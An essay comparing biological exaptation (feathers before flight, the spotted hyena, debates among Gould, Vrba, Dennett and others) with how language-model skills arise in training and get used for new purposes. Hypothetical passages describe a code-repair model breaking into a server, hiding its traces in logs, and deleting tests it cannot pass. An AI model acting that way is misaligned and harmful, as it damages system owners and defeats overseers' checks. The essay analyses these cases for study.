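# Exaptation in biology and AI: when a skill trained for one purpose comes to serve another

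## What exaptation is, and what its counterpart in AI would be

Birds use feathers to fly, but the first feathered animals could not fly, so feathers cannot have arisen for flight. Feathers are an exaptation, biologists' term for a trait that arose for one use, or for none, and later came to serve another. The palaeontologists Gould and Vrba (1982) coined the word in *Exaptation* because their colleagues tended to call every useful trait an adaptation, whatever its history.

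A similar question now comes up about artificial intelligence. A language model that learned to write software for paying customers can also help someone break into a computer, and one that learned to explain things clearly can also persuade people of something false. Training may have built these harmful abilities directly, or it may have built general, harmless abilities that were later put to harmful use. Biologists have argued for decades about how to tell such histories apart and whether the difference matters, and feathers are the case they know best.

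### Feathers before flight

Gould and Vrba began with *Archaeopteryx*, the earliest bird known to them, from the late Jurassic. Its breastbone, ribs and shoulder joint suggest that it was capable of only the simplest flight, yet it was thoroughly covered in feathers. Many palaeontologists concluded that feathers had first served to keep an ancestor warm. Gould and Vrba then drew on John Ostrom's proposal that larger feathers on the hands and arms gave a running predator a broader surface for catching insects. If so, selection for catching insects enlarged the feathers and arranged them along the arm, incidentally forming most of a wing. Later selection on the skeleton, feathers and muscle control produced flight.

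Their last step concerns a living bird, the black heron of Africa, which uses its wings for fishing as well as flying. Standing in shallow water, it stretches both wings forward into a canopy, whose shadow lets it see the fish. Its wings and feathers seem no different from those of closely related species that do not hunt this way. The evolutionary change was in its behaviour, which appears to have a genetic basis.

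Gould and Vrba used the sequence as a familiar set of hypotheses to try out their vocabulary on, without asserting that it was correct. But they did say that if anyone found a small, running, feathered dinosaur ancestral to birds, then early feathers were exaptations for flight.

Nobody had such a fossil in 1982. The first good candidate was *Sinosauropteryx*, a small Chinese dinosaur with a coat of simply branched filaments. *China shares fossil treasures with the world* dates its description to 1996. Critics replied that the filaments in fossils like this were fibres of collagen, a structural protein, or that the animals were flightless birds. Scientific American's *Dinosaur Discovery Shows Feathers Came Before Flight* described those objections and reported on a later, remarkably complete specimen, which it presented as the strongest evidence up to then that feathers came before flight.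 Many more feathered dinosaurs were found afterwards. Xu and Barrett (2025), in *The origin and early evolution of feathers*, treat it as settled that feathers appeared before both birds and flight.

*Sinosauropteryx* lived in the early Cretaceous, after *Archaeopteryx*, so it was a cousin of the birds, not their ancestor, and is not quite the fossil that Gould and Vrba asked for. The argument therefore relies on the family tree. Several lines of two-legged, mostly meat-eating dinosaurs had feathers, including some that split off well before birds appeared. The simplest explanation is that they inherited feathers from a shared ancestor. The order in which feather types appear on the tree fits this explanation. Xu and Barrett find single filaments on the earliest branch with known feathers and branched ones on somewhat later branches. Vaned feathers, with a shaft and a flat blade on either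 side, first appear in Pennaraptora, the group of dinosaurs that includes birds. Vanes of unequal width, like those of modern flight feathers, appear in a smaller group within Pennaraptora. Xu and Barrett think that flight may have begun around the origin of Pennaraptora.

A flightless animal with good feathers may descend from fliers, as an ostrich does. Fossils of *Anchiornis*, a pennaraptoran about 160 million years old, suggest that some dinosaurs evolved flight and then lost it (Nautilus, 2025). A flightless pennaraptoran is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that feathers came before flight. The animals with simple filaments are better evidence, because their lineages branched off before flight probably arose and their filaments would have been poorly suited to flying.

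The original function of feathers is much less settled. Mike Benton, a palaeontologist quoted by the University of Bristol, argues that they arose purely for insulation about 250 million years ago, as reptiles were becoming faster and perhaps warm-blooded, and that display and flight came much later. He relies on evidence from pterosaurs, the flying reptiles related to dinosaurs, some of which had tufts and down. In the University of Alberta's *Sex appeal helped dinosaurs take flight*, the palaeontologist Scott Persons also starts with insulation, but he makes sexual display the intermediate step, where Ostrom had put catching insects. Persons argues that a simple feather could grow more elaborate by small steps if each step made its owner more attractive.

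The best evidence for early display comes from pigment. Cincotta, Nicolaï and colleagues (2022), in *Pterosaur melanosomes support signalling functions for early feathers*, measured 2,994 melanosomes, the tiny bodies that hold pigment, in the head crest of a Brazilian pterosaur. In living birds, melanosome shape is related to feather colour. Melanosomes in earlier pterosaur specimens all had one rounded shape, which suggested that the feathers varied little in colour and were more likely to have served as insulation. In the new specimen, the melanosomes were long in the single filaments and egg-shaped in the branched feathers, so the two kinds of feather probably had different colours.

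This makes early display more plausible but doesn't show that it came first. The specimen is at least 100 million years younger than the date Benton gives for the first feathers, and Cincotta and colleagues note that the dense covering of pterosaur feathers would suit an animal that needed to keep warm. Pterosaur fuzz may also not be feathers at all. *Estimating Ancestral States of Complex Characters* tested 63 combinations of evolutionary model and family tree, and only seven put feathers in the common ancestor of pterosaurs and dinosaurs. Most favoured several separate origins, with the filaments that led to bird feathers appearing between 190 and 212 million years ago. If so, we can learn little from a pterosaur's colours about why the ancestors of birds grew feathers. Xu and Barrett don't settle whether the first use was insulation, camouflage or display, and point out that one coat could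 have served all three purposes.

Ostrom's idea that feathered arms served as an insect net has fared worst. In *Escape behaviors in prey and the evolution of pennaceous plumage in dinosaurs* (2024), Park, Son and colleagues say the early use of vaned feathers remains unclear, and they treat the net as one of ten proposals, along with gliding, brooding eggs and pouncing on prey. They count the bright patches on early vaned feathers as evidence against it, since an animal that swept up insects would have done better to be inconspicuous. They propose instead that small feathered arms startled prey out of hiding. To test this, they built a robot shaped like *Caudipteryx*, an early pennaraptoran, and had it display to grasshoppers. The insects fled more often when the robot had feathered arms, especially with contrasting patterns. The experiment shows how living grasshoppers react, and Park and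 colleagues acknowledge that extending the result to dinosaurs is an analogy. Simulations of dinosaurs have since supported the same proposal, according to Science News' *If wings came before flight, what were they for?* (2026).

The last stage of the 1982 scenario is well established, the first is plausible, and the middle is unknown. Biologists can still call feathers an exaptation for flight without knowing their original function, as long as they know it was something other than flight.

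### The vocabulary

Gould and Vrba reserve the word adaptation for a trait that natural selection shaped for its current use. If selection enlarged the arm feathers because they caught insects, large arm feathers were an adaptation for catching insects. The function of a trait is what selection favoured it for. If the first feathers evolved for insulation, their function was to keep heat in. An effect is any other consequence or use of the trait, however valuable. When a feathered animal first got some lift from its arms, the lift was an effect.

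The same feather can be an adaptation for one use and an exaptation for another, so both terms need a stated use. An exaptation also need not have had an earlier use. Gould and Vrba took an example from Darwin. The bones of a young mammal's skull have not yet fused, and the gaps between them help the head through the birth canal. Young birds and reptiles have the same gaps, even though they hatch from eggs. Darwin concluded that the gaps came from the way skulls grow, and that mammals later took advantage of them.

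Co-option is the event or process that gives an existing trait a new use. The trait is seldom perfect for that use at first, and selection may then modify it further. Gould and Vrba call the resulting improvements secondary adaptations. The uneven vanes of flight feathers are a likely example, because the basic feather was an exaptation for flight and selection refined its shape afterwards. The black heron's behaviour changed when it began using its wings to shade water, but the wings show no such refinement for that use.

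Before a trait is co-opted, its new use is latent, meaning that the trait could already serve that use but does not yet do so for its owner. Flight was a latent use of feathers when feathered dinosaurs still lived on the ground. Gould and Vrba call a trait at this stage a preaptation. They meant the term to replace "preadaptation", which embarrassed biologists because it seemed to imply that evolution plans ahead. They also say that applying the label takes hindsight. Palaeontologists have that hindsight, but someone deciding whether to release an AI model wants to know its latent uses before anyone else finds them.

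### How a language model gets its skills

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers usually train it in several stages.

The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. The training program takes a huge body of writing, including web pages, books and computer code, and asks for a prediction at every position. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the total error:

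L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token that actually appeared at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it after seeing the tokens before it. The lower that probability, the larger the loss. No term in the formula refers to programming, chemistry or persuasion, but many kinds of skill form because they reduce the loss. For example, it is hard to predict the next line of a program without some grasp of what the program does.

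The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on selected examples, such as questions paired with good answers. The arithmetic can be the same as in pretraining, but the examples now show how the developer wants the model to behave.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and a grader scores its attempts. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts that scored better than usual more likely. An attempt the model never makes can't be scored, so this stage depends on which attempts the earlier stages have made possible. It can still improve a model a lot, because small improvements make better attempts possible later.

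Training gives a model both skills and propensities, which people often confuse. A skill, or capability, is something the model can do when it tries or is asked. A propensity is how readily it does that thing in given circumstances. Suppose two models can write equally convincing fraudulent emails, but one refuses 99 requests in 100 and the other refuses none. They have the same skill but very different propensities. Testers measure a skill by giving the model every encouragement to do its best, and a propensity by setting up a realistic situation and counting how often the model does the thing. Teaching a model to refuse changes its propensity but may leave the skill almost unchanged.

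The black heron, which uses its wings to cast a shadow on the water when it fishes, illustrates the difference. Its relatives have much the same wings and presumably could cast much the same shadow, but they don't fish that way because they lack the behaviour. A biologist who examined only the wings could not tell which bird fishes this way, and someone who tests only what a model can do may likewise learn little about what it will do.

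### The proposed correspondence

Put side by side, the two histories match up roughly as follows.

| In biology | In AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| A trait, such as a feather | A skill, such as finding faults in code | A feather has edges; it is often unclear where one skill stops and the next begins |
| Natural selection | Training, through prediction error and then reward | Developers choose what training favours; nobody chooses for natural selection |
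| A new environment or way of life | Deployment, where users bring tasks of their own | Selection continues in the new environment; a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed |

The last row shows the comparison's most serious weakness. Gould and Vrba define an exaptation as a feature that now enhances an organism's fitness, meaning its success in surviving and reproducing, although selection did not build it for that role. Flight helped feathered animals leave descendants, so it spread, and selection went on to improve the feathers. The harmful use of an AI skill may bring the model no such benefit. If a criminal uses a released model to rob a bank's customers, the robbery brings the model no reward and does not change its weights. By Gould and Vrba's definition, the robbery is not an exaptation. It may be more like an insect circling a street lamp, an old response that does the insect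 no good in a new environment.

The parallel could be defended in two ways. One is to count the criminal's profit as the payoff. Success does encourage more attempts and imitation, but this spreads a practice among criminals and does not improve the model's skill. The exception is if somebody trains a model on the successful attacks, which would be much closer to secondary adaptation. The other defense is to drop the condition about fitness and keep only the historical claim that a skill arose for one use and later came to serve another. This claim is weaker than the biological one and gives no reason to expect the harmful use to spread or improve by itself, but it is still a claim about what happened and can be true or false of a particular model.

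The middle row raises a different problem. Gould and Vrba say that exaptations originate at random with respect to their later effects. Feathers that kept dinosaurs warm, for example, did not evolve for flight. But an AI developer can often list a skill's latent uses before training begins. A company that trains a model to find faults in software knows that attackers look for faults too. Calling a harmful use an exaptation therefore does not show that it was unforeseeable.

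For example, a developer might use reinforcement learning to train a model to repair code. The model receives a faulty program, writes a change, and gets a reward if the program then passes its tests. After release, someone gives the model the code that runs a company's server and asks it to find a way to break in. The model reads the code, finds that the program accepts a message without checking its length, and identifies what sort of message would make it fail. A careful repairer would take the same steps, but instead of writing a patch, the model writes the message, sends it, and gets into the system.

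Whether the break-in counts as exaptation depends on whether training ever rewarded breaking in, or only repair. If the model was rewarded only for repaired programs that passed their tests, then breaking in was a latent use of the skill, and the person who asked for it co-opted the skill. If some of the exercises also rewarded a working attack, perhaps as proof that a fault was real, then training selected partly for attacking, and the skill is closer to an adaptation. Pretraining makes the distinction less clear, because a model that has learned to predict published accounts of break-ins has had some training on the subject, though not in carrying one out. The break-in would look the same in all these cases, so an investigator would have to find out what the model was trained on and what it was rewarded for.

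## The view that a trait's origin decides what it is for

Some people think a trait is for whatever selection favoured it for when it arose. They don't count later uses, even ones the animal would die without. They generalise from cases like the gaps in a young mammal's skull. Darwin accepted that these gaps might be indispensable for birth, but he refused to call them an adaptation for it because animals that hatch from eggs have them too.

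The biologist George Williams turned Darwin's caution into a rule in his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*. He wanted biologists to call something a trait's function only when they could attribute the trait's design to long selection for that role, and to call everything else an effect. One of his examples was a fox that struggles through deep snow to a henhouse. On later trips it follows its own track, and the energy it saves may keep it alive. Under Williams's rule, the function of the fox's paws is still walking, and the path is an effect.

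Gould and Vrba adopted this distinction and accused their colleagues of neglecting it. They argued that biologists tend to find out what a trait is good for now and then assume it evolved for that. Some of the resulting explanations can't be right even in principle, because a benefit that arrives later can't explain why a trait arose. For example, animal genomes contain huge amounts of repeated DNA, and some biologists argued that the copies exist because evolution depends on them, since a spare copy of a gene can change while the original keeps doing its job. Gould and Vrba agreed that the spare copies may have mattered a great deal, but only after they had accumulated. To explain the accumulation, they pointed to a different proposal, that some pieces of DNA copy themselves and spread as long as they do the animal no noticeable harm.

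### The spotted hyena

Gould and Vrba's main example was the spotted hyena. The female has no external vagina, and she urinates, mates and gives birth through a clitoris that is about the size of a penis and can become erect. Her fused labia look like a scrotum. Hans Kruuk, the leading expert on the species, noticed in 1972 that hyenas use these organs in greeting. Hyenas spend long periods alone before rejoining their clan. When two meet, they stand side by side facing opposite ways, each lifts a hind leg, and they sniff and lick each other's genitals for 10 to 15 seconds. Kruuk could think of no other purpose for the female's anatomy. He suggested that it evolved because a conspicuous structure to sniff keeps the partners together longer and helps restore their bond.

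Gould and Vrba thought he had missed an obvious alternative. The penis and the clitoris develop from the same embryonic tissue, and high levels of androgens, the group of hormones that includes testosterone, can enlarge a clitoris and fuse the labia. Female spotted hyenas are also larger than the males and dominate them, and hormones often influence both size and dominance in mammals. Perhaps selection favoured large, dominant females with high androgen levels, and the androgens produced the unusual genitals as a side effect. The genitals would then have been co-opted for the greeting.

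This alternative had a testable premise. In 1979 Racey and Skinner compared the spotted hyena with two relatives, the brown and striped hyenas, whose females neither dominate the males nor have such genitals. Male and female spotted hyenas had similar levels of androgens in their blood, while in the other two species the males had more. Gould and Vrba cited the result as support but did not claim that their alternative had to be correct. The evidence was thin. Conley, Place and colleagues (2020) point out in *Spotted hyaenas and the sexual spectrum* that the adult comparison used single blood samples and that the evidence from the womb came from one pregnant female with twin daughters.

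To test directly whether androgens build the female's phallus, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, gave pregnant hyenas in a captive colony two drugs, one that blocks the androgen receptor and one that stops the body from converting testosterone into a more potent form. If androgens were responsible, the daughters should have had ordinary mammalian genitals. *Androgens and masculinization of genitalia in the spotted hyaena*, the 1998 account of the experiment, describes feminising effects in both sexes but no female with a typical clitoris and an external vagina. The treated daughters had a shorter clitoris with a wider, more elastic opening. According to Conley and colleagues, the false scrotum formed as usual. The phallus also takes its basic form long before the fetus's own ovaries or testes can make androgens. *The Ontogeny of the Urogenital System of the Spotted Hyena*,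 by Cunha, Place and colleagues, concludes that the overall size and shape of the phallus don't depend on androgens in either sex, and that hormones from the mother's ovaries don't appear to be responsible.

So the hormonal alternative doesn't explain the basic structure, although androgens do affect the details. That doesn't show Kruuk was right, because greeting is a present use, and a present use is compatible with many histories. The structure also has disadvantages. Conley and colleagues report that treated females later gave birth more easily. *Transient Masculinization in the Fossa, Cryptoprocta ferox (Carnivora, Viverridae)*, a paper on a Madagascan carnivore, describes the benefits of lifelong masculinisation in female mammals as unclear after decades of study. Even so, *Sexual Selection as a Driver of Shared Neural and Reproductive Mechanisms*, a 2026 review, lists spotted hyenas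 among the animals that mimic the other sex to gain a reproductive advantage.

Gould and Vrba were probably wrong about the hyena, but I think the episode supports their method. They asked how the anatomy arose, which led to a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. Kruuk's observation of the greeting alone could not have ruled out any explanation of the anatomy's origin.

### The rule for AI

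The human brain is a closer comparison to a language model than a hyena's anatomy is. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, denied that selection had built the brain. He believed that people in what he regarded as primitive societies had the same mental capacities as Victorians but used few of them, and selection can't build something for a use it doesn't yet have. Gould and Vrba credit Darwin with seeing the mistake. Selection can build a brain for one set of tasks, and a brain that complex can then do many others.

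On this view, if a developer trains a skill on benign tasks and someone later uses it to do harm, the harm is an effect of the skill and isn't evidence that training selected for harm. This reasoning holds even if the harm doesn't benefit the model and so isn't an exaptation in the full biological sense.

A break-in by a model is very weak evidence of what its training rewarded, though not literally none. An observation supports one history over another to the extent that it is more probable under the first, and a break-in is about as probable whether training rewarded attacks or only repairs. Other details could be stronger evidence. Suppose the model also hides its traces in the server's logs, efficiently and without being asked. Repairing code gives little practice at that, so an investigator would have reason to look for training that gave more. Likewise, a model that has only ever done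 useful work may still have learned its skill from exercises in attacking.

### Predictions from origin

A trait's origin matters for more than labels, because knowing where a skill came from can also help us predict how it will perform in a new use. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) made this argument about language models in *Embers of Autoregression*, when GPT-4 was the strongest of them. They started with biology. Clark's nutcracker, which stores thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends less on stored seeds. They also gave an example of co-option. The mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs, and humans get lower back pain from walking on two. We would not expect that pain if we knew only that the spine now supports an upright walker.

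Language models learned to predict the next word of Internet text, and people then used them for arithmetic, ciphers and much else. (Autoregression is the technical name for this kind of prediction.) McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do worse on tasks that are rare in that text, even when the rare task is no harder. They also predicted that models would do worse when the right answer is an improbable piece of text. To see why, write x for the prompt and y for a possible answer. By Bayes' rule,

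P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) · P(y)

In a cipher, only one message y could have produced the coded text x. P(x | y) should therefore be zero for every other message, and P(y), which measures how ordinary the message is as English, should make no difference. But a neural network's estimates are imperfect and seldom exactly zero, so several messages remain plausible and P(y) favours the ordinary-sounding ones. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it carried out this calculation, not that it does so.

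They tested the predictions with shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The method is the same for every shift, but in a large sample of web text the most frequent shifts were 1, the natural textbook example; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 13, which people on Internet forums use to hide spoilers. The researchers told each model which shift to undo, showed it an example and had it decode 100 sentences from a news site. GPT-4 got 82% right with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least 50% with a shift of 13, but 2% with a shift of 2 and less than 3% with every other shift. Some of its wrong answers were fluent sentences, as when it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" in a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

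To test the second prediction, they kept the shift at 13 and made the hidden sentences less probable, first by substituting unlikely words and then by shuffling the words. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on the ordinary sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones.

Sorting is a useful test because the theory also predicts where there should be no difference in scores. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 scored 80% on alphabetical sorting and 32% on reverse alphabetical sorting. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending.

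The two predictions don't support the view equally well. Neural networks generally do better at what they have practised more, so rare tasks would be harder after almost any kind of training. The pull towards probable sentences is more specific to a system that learned by predicting text. One result doesn't fit neatly, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which was by far the most common shift in the web sample. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's real training data may have had a different mix of documents.

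The GPT-4 scores are now dated, and a better test of the idea is whether the pattern survives further training of a different kind. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare tasks. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. The gap in accuracy between rare and common tasks had almost disappeared, but it returned when the researchers made the problems harder. o1 was almost as accurate at forming acronyms from the second letters of words as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), but it used far more tokens on the second-letter version.

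Later tests with different methods point in much the same direction. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decoded a cipher correctly, but its reasoning repeatedly expressed doubt about the answer because the output "does not make sense in English". In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small open models that were not reasoning models random strings of letters, for which every shift is equally plausible, and asked which shift had produced them. Each model favoured some shifts over others, but the favoured shifts differed between models. In *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026), GPT-5, a reasoning model, used more tokens on short programs when they were in an unfamiliar form and still got fewer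 of them right.

Familiar facts, like familiar forms, can interfere with a model's performance. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tested models on tables with entries altered to contradict real-world facts. GPT-5.4-Mini lost no accuracy when it only had to look up a cell, but it lost about 10 points on harder questions and about 19 on the hardest. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan asked over a hundred model variants to count repeated symbols. Each was accurate up to some limit and then began to guess, often at round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. Extra reasoning helped little. Dai and Fan think the models run out of a limited set of internal states for keeping count. That would explain why they fail, but the preference for round numbers looks more like something learned from text. GPT-4 had earlier counted 29 letters as 30, and McCoy and colleagues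 noted that 30 appears in print much more often than 29.

All this evidence shows which of two tasks is harder for a model, not that the model can't do the harder one, as *Embers of Autoregression* states. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) prompts a model to work out a general strategy for a task first, and this improved accuracy most on the uncommon shifts. Further training can improve a skill much more. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open research problem in mathematics in a single attempt in May 2026. A skill's origin in next-word prediction is a poor guide to its upper limit. McCoy and colleagues similarly concluded from o1 that an account of what shaped a model has to include every kind of optimisation applied to it, not just the first.

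### When the history is missing

Some of Gould and Vrba's colleagues preferred to define adaptation by present benefit because they could measure it. A biologist can watch hyenas greet each other, but the evidence of how their anatomy arose may be permanently lost. Daniel Dennett instead objects that every adaptation turns out to be an exaptation if we trace its history back far enough.

Gould and Vrba answered the practical worry by offering a separate word, "aptation", for anything useful now, whatever its history, so that people could still study present benefit as before. They also argued that difficulty was no reason to stop asking about origins, because similar results can come about by different routes and it is an evolutionist's job to find out which one a lineage took. They considered the problem hard but not hopeless, and described the fossil that would settle it for feathers.

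That reply works well for feathers but less well for the hyena, where decades of research have ruled out a leading hypothesis without establishing another. We may never know the original function of some traits, and in those cases we can't use this view to decide what the trait is for.

In principle, AI developers are in a much better position than palaeontologists, because they can keep the training text, the grader's code and every scored attempt. Outsiders usually have none of this. McCoy and colleagues had to use a public sample of web text in place of GPT-4's training data, so they could only guess why the odd result with a shift of 13 occurred. Even a complete archive only records what went into training. Finding out which examples produced a given skill takes further work, such as retraining the model without some of them.

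### How finely to describe a function

Complete records would still leave a problem that I think is more serious. The model that learned to repair code got a reward whenever the program passed its tests. We could say that training selected the model's skill for passing tests, for writing correct code or for finishing the user's task. All three descriptions fit as long as good repairs pass and bad ones fail. But if the model deletes a test it can't pass, the skill is doing what training selected it for under the first description and malfunctioning under the second.

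Philosophers have argued over the same problem in frogs. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. Most of these are flies, but it will also snap at a pellet that someone rolls past. The snap could be for catching flies or for catching small dark things. Jerry Fodor argued in *A Theory of Content* (1990) that natural selection can't settle which, because where nearly all the small dark things are flies, a frog that aims at flies eats as well as one that aims at small dark things.

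Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984) distinguishes the things that are selected from the property they are selected for. He described a toy in which balls of several sizes fall through layers with smaller and smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these all happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, because their size gets them through the holes. With the grader, passing the tests corresponds to size and correctness to colour. Correctness affects the reward only through the tests, so a wrong program that passes a weak test earns the full reward.

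Ruth Millikan's *Biosemantics* (1989) answers the frog problem by looking at what the rest of the frog needs. It argues that the snap is for catching food, because snapping has helped frogs only when they swallowed food. The same argument doesn't show that a model's coding skill is for writing correct code. A frog that swallows a pellet stays hungry, but a model that passes a weak test with a wrong program loses nothing. The developer wanted correct code and may have chosen the tests for that reason, but the training process responded only to the score.

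Sober's distinction doesn't always settle what a skill is for. Training might have selected for passing the tests by repairing the program, or for passing them by any available means. If some attempts during training tampered with the tests and scored well, training rewarded tampering. If the grader caught and penalised those attempts, training selected against tampering. If no attempt tampered, the reward never distinguished between the two descriptions, and nothing else in the training history could. In that case the function is indeterminate, however complete the records are.

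Karen Neander's *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning* (1995) considers how to describe a trait's function when several descriptions are true. She imagined antelopes with a changed form of haemoglobin that takes up more oxygen, which lets them live on higher ground and reach better pasture. Selection favoured the change for all three effects, because each led to the next. Neander thought that we should describe a part's function by what the part itself contributes, which here is taking up oxygen.

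Her advice complicates the rule about AI. The skill of repairing code includes finding the inputs that make a program fail, which happens before anyone writes a patch. An intruder who asks the model to find such inputs is using that part of the skill for exactly what training selected it for. Only the later step, breaking in, is an effect. So the claim that harm is an effect may be true of the whole attack but false of the stage that required the most skill. Anyone who relies on the rule has to say which stage they mean.

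Experiments can narrow the choice of description. GPT-4 succeeded at decoding ciphers with shifts of 1 and 3 but scored only 2% with a shift of 2, so it had learned something much narrower than "decoding shift ciphers." A tester could run a similar experiment on the code-repairing model by giving it programs whose tests are wrong, so that it can't both pass the tests and write correct code. The result would show which of the two the model now pursues, but not whether the reward or something in its earlier training taught it to.

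## The view that only present use matters

Some biologists would be content with an experiment like that, because they think only a trait's present use matters. They call a trait an adaptation if it now helps its owner survive and reproduce, however it arose. Other critics of Gould and Vrba also want to drop the word exaptation, but because they think every trait has changed its use at some point, so the word applies to all of them. People often treat these two objections as one, although someone could accept either and reject the other.

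### Adaptation as present benefit

The evolutionary biologist Walter Bock held that a feature's origin has no bearing on whether it is an adaptation. His *Ecological Aspects of the Evolutionary Processes* (2003) defines an adaptation as any feature that, on average, raises an individual's fitness relative to others in its population. He judges each feature against an environmental demand, such as cold weather or a predator. A bird's feathers hold in heat, help it fly and keep out water, so Bock counts them as adaptations to all three demands, whichever use came first. As Gould and Vrba pointed out, he would also have to call the gaps in a young mammal's skull an adaptation for birth, which Darwin refused to do.

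Bock calls exaptation "simply nonsense" and compares a trait to water, which is the same substance whether it came from burning hydrogen or from breaking down hydrogen peroxide. The comparison is right insofar as history can affect what a trait does today only through what the trait is like today, so two identical wings would fly equally well whatever their pasts. But a chemist who knows that a liquid is pure water can look up how it will behave at any temperature. Biologists seldom know a trait that completely, and they may learn something from its history about the parts they haven't examined.

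Hudson Reeve and Paul Sherman put the idea into a form that field biologists can apply. In *Adaptations* (2001), they define an adaptation as the variant of a trait with the highest reproductive success among a specified set of variants in a given environment. To find out whether the black heron's canopy is an adaptation, a biologist could compare herons that fish this way with herons that don't, in the same waters, and count the young each group raises. The answer might differ in another lake or with other variants, but the biologist would not need fossils to find it.

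Reeve and Sherman set out this view in 1993. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, trace it to doubts about whether biologists can reconstruct evolutionary histories accurately. If a claim about function is a claim about history, it is as uncertain as the history. Lauder, Leroi and Rose (1993), in *Adaptations and History*, gave grounds for such doubts. Genes often influence several traits at once, so a trait may have spread because selection favoured another trait influenced by the same genes. The problem is especially hard when a trait arose only once, because biologists have no second origin to compare.

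Defining function by present benefit also handles new traits more naturally. Sterelny and Griffiths describe a bacterium that picks up a piece of DNA and becomes the first organism ever to resist a certain antibiotic. On a strictly historical view, resistance isn't yet the function of the new protein, because selection has had no time to favour it, but a doctor treating the infection only needs to know that the drug will fail.

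However, present benefit is often hard to test. Bock requires observations of the organism in its normal environment, and he admits that biologists can't make them for any fossil species or for many living ones. About a tenth of New Zealand's trees have tangled branches that fork at wide angles, which may protect them from extremes of climate or from browsing by moas, large extinct birds. Bock argues that this branching could be an adaptation to both. Since biologists can't observe moas browsing, they would still have to reconstruct the past to test that part of the claim.

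Present benefit also can't explain why a trait exists. Reading is a great advantage in most modern societies, but Sterelny and Griffiths think it almost certainly depends on more general mental abilities that haven't changed in the few thousand years since literacy began to spread. They call such a trait adaptive, and reserve the word adaptation for traits that exist because selection favoured them. Given this distinction, Bock and Darwin don't have to disagree, because Bock was asking what a trait does for its owner now and Darwin was asking how the owner came to have it.

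### Whether every adaptation is an exaptation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought history was relevant. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett (1995) agrees that "preadaptation" was a terrible term and says that replacing it might have been a wise reform, but he objects to Gould's presenting exaptation as an alternative to orthodox Darwinism. He argues that no function is eternal, so every adaptation, if traced back far enough, developed from an earlier structure that had some other use or none. He concludes that every adaptation is an exaptation and that orthodox Darwinists never thought otherwise.

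The biologist Greg Mayer made a similar argument about penguins, after a video called their wings an exaptation. Mayer (2015), in *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form*, traces the flipper back through the wing of a flying bird to the front leg of a dinosaur. Selection modified the limb at each stage. The flipper's bones are solid, flattened and knife-edged, which helps the bird dive, and the earliest known fossil penguins had not fully developed all these features. Mayer counts each of these changes as an adaptation for swimming, just as earlier changes were adaptations for flying, and calls the pattern "sequential adaptation". He says the term "exaptation" is vacuous if it means only that later adaptations build on existing structures.

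Gould and Vrba had described much the same pattern in birds, as a series of adaptations that each became an exaptation for the next use, so their disagreement with Mayer about penguins is mostly about words. But Mayer's details also reveal a gap in Dennett's argument. Dennett shows that every structure had a predecessor with another use or none, and concludes that the structure itself is an exaptation. A penguin's wing bones once served for flight, but the knife edge on them was never used for flight if it first appeared in birds that already swam. In that case, the edge is an adaptation for swimming by Gould and Vrba's definition, however far back we trace the limb, while the wing is an exaptation for swimming. Dennett's conclusion seems to follow only if we label the whole limb without saying which feature we mean.

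The term "sequential adaptation" also leaves out some cases. Mayer discusses the kea, a New Zealand parrot whose hooked beak is suited to foraging in soil and wood. Keas also use it to cut through the skin of living sheep. He says this may be no more than flexible behaviour with the tools available, and selection may not have changed the beak for it. If so, there is no second adaptation in the sequence. Mayer returns to older terms, including "preadaptation", for a trait that has found a new use but has not yet improved for it. Biologists evidently need a word for that stage. It is also the stage that matters most for AI, because a released model whose weights stay fixed can be put to new uses but does not change to suit them.

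In 1998, Buss, Haselton and colleagues answered Dennett on other grounds in *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels*. They accept that the distinction may be a matter of degree, because an exaptation often acquires further adaptations for its new use. But they think it is still worth asking how much a new use depends on an old structure, since the old use can explain features that the new one doesn't. They give the example of feathers, whose heat-retaining features don't seem to contribute to flight but make sense if feathers first kept animals warm.

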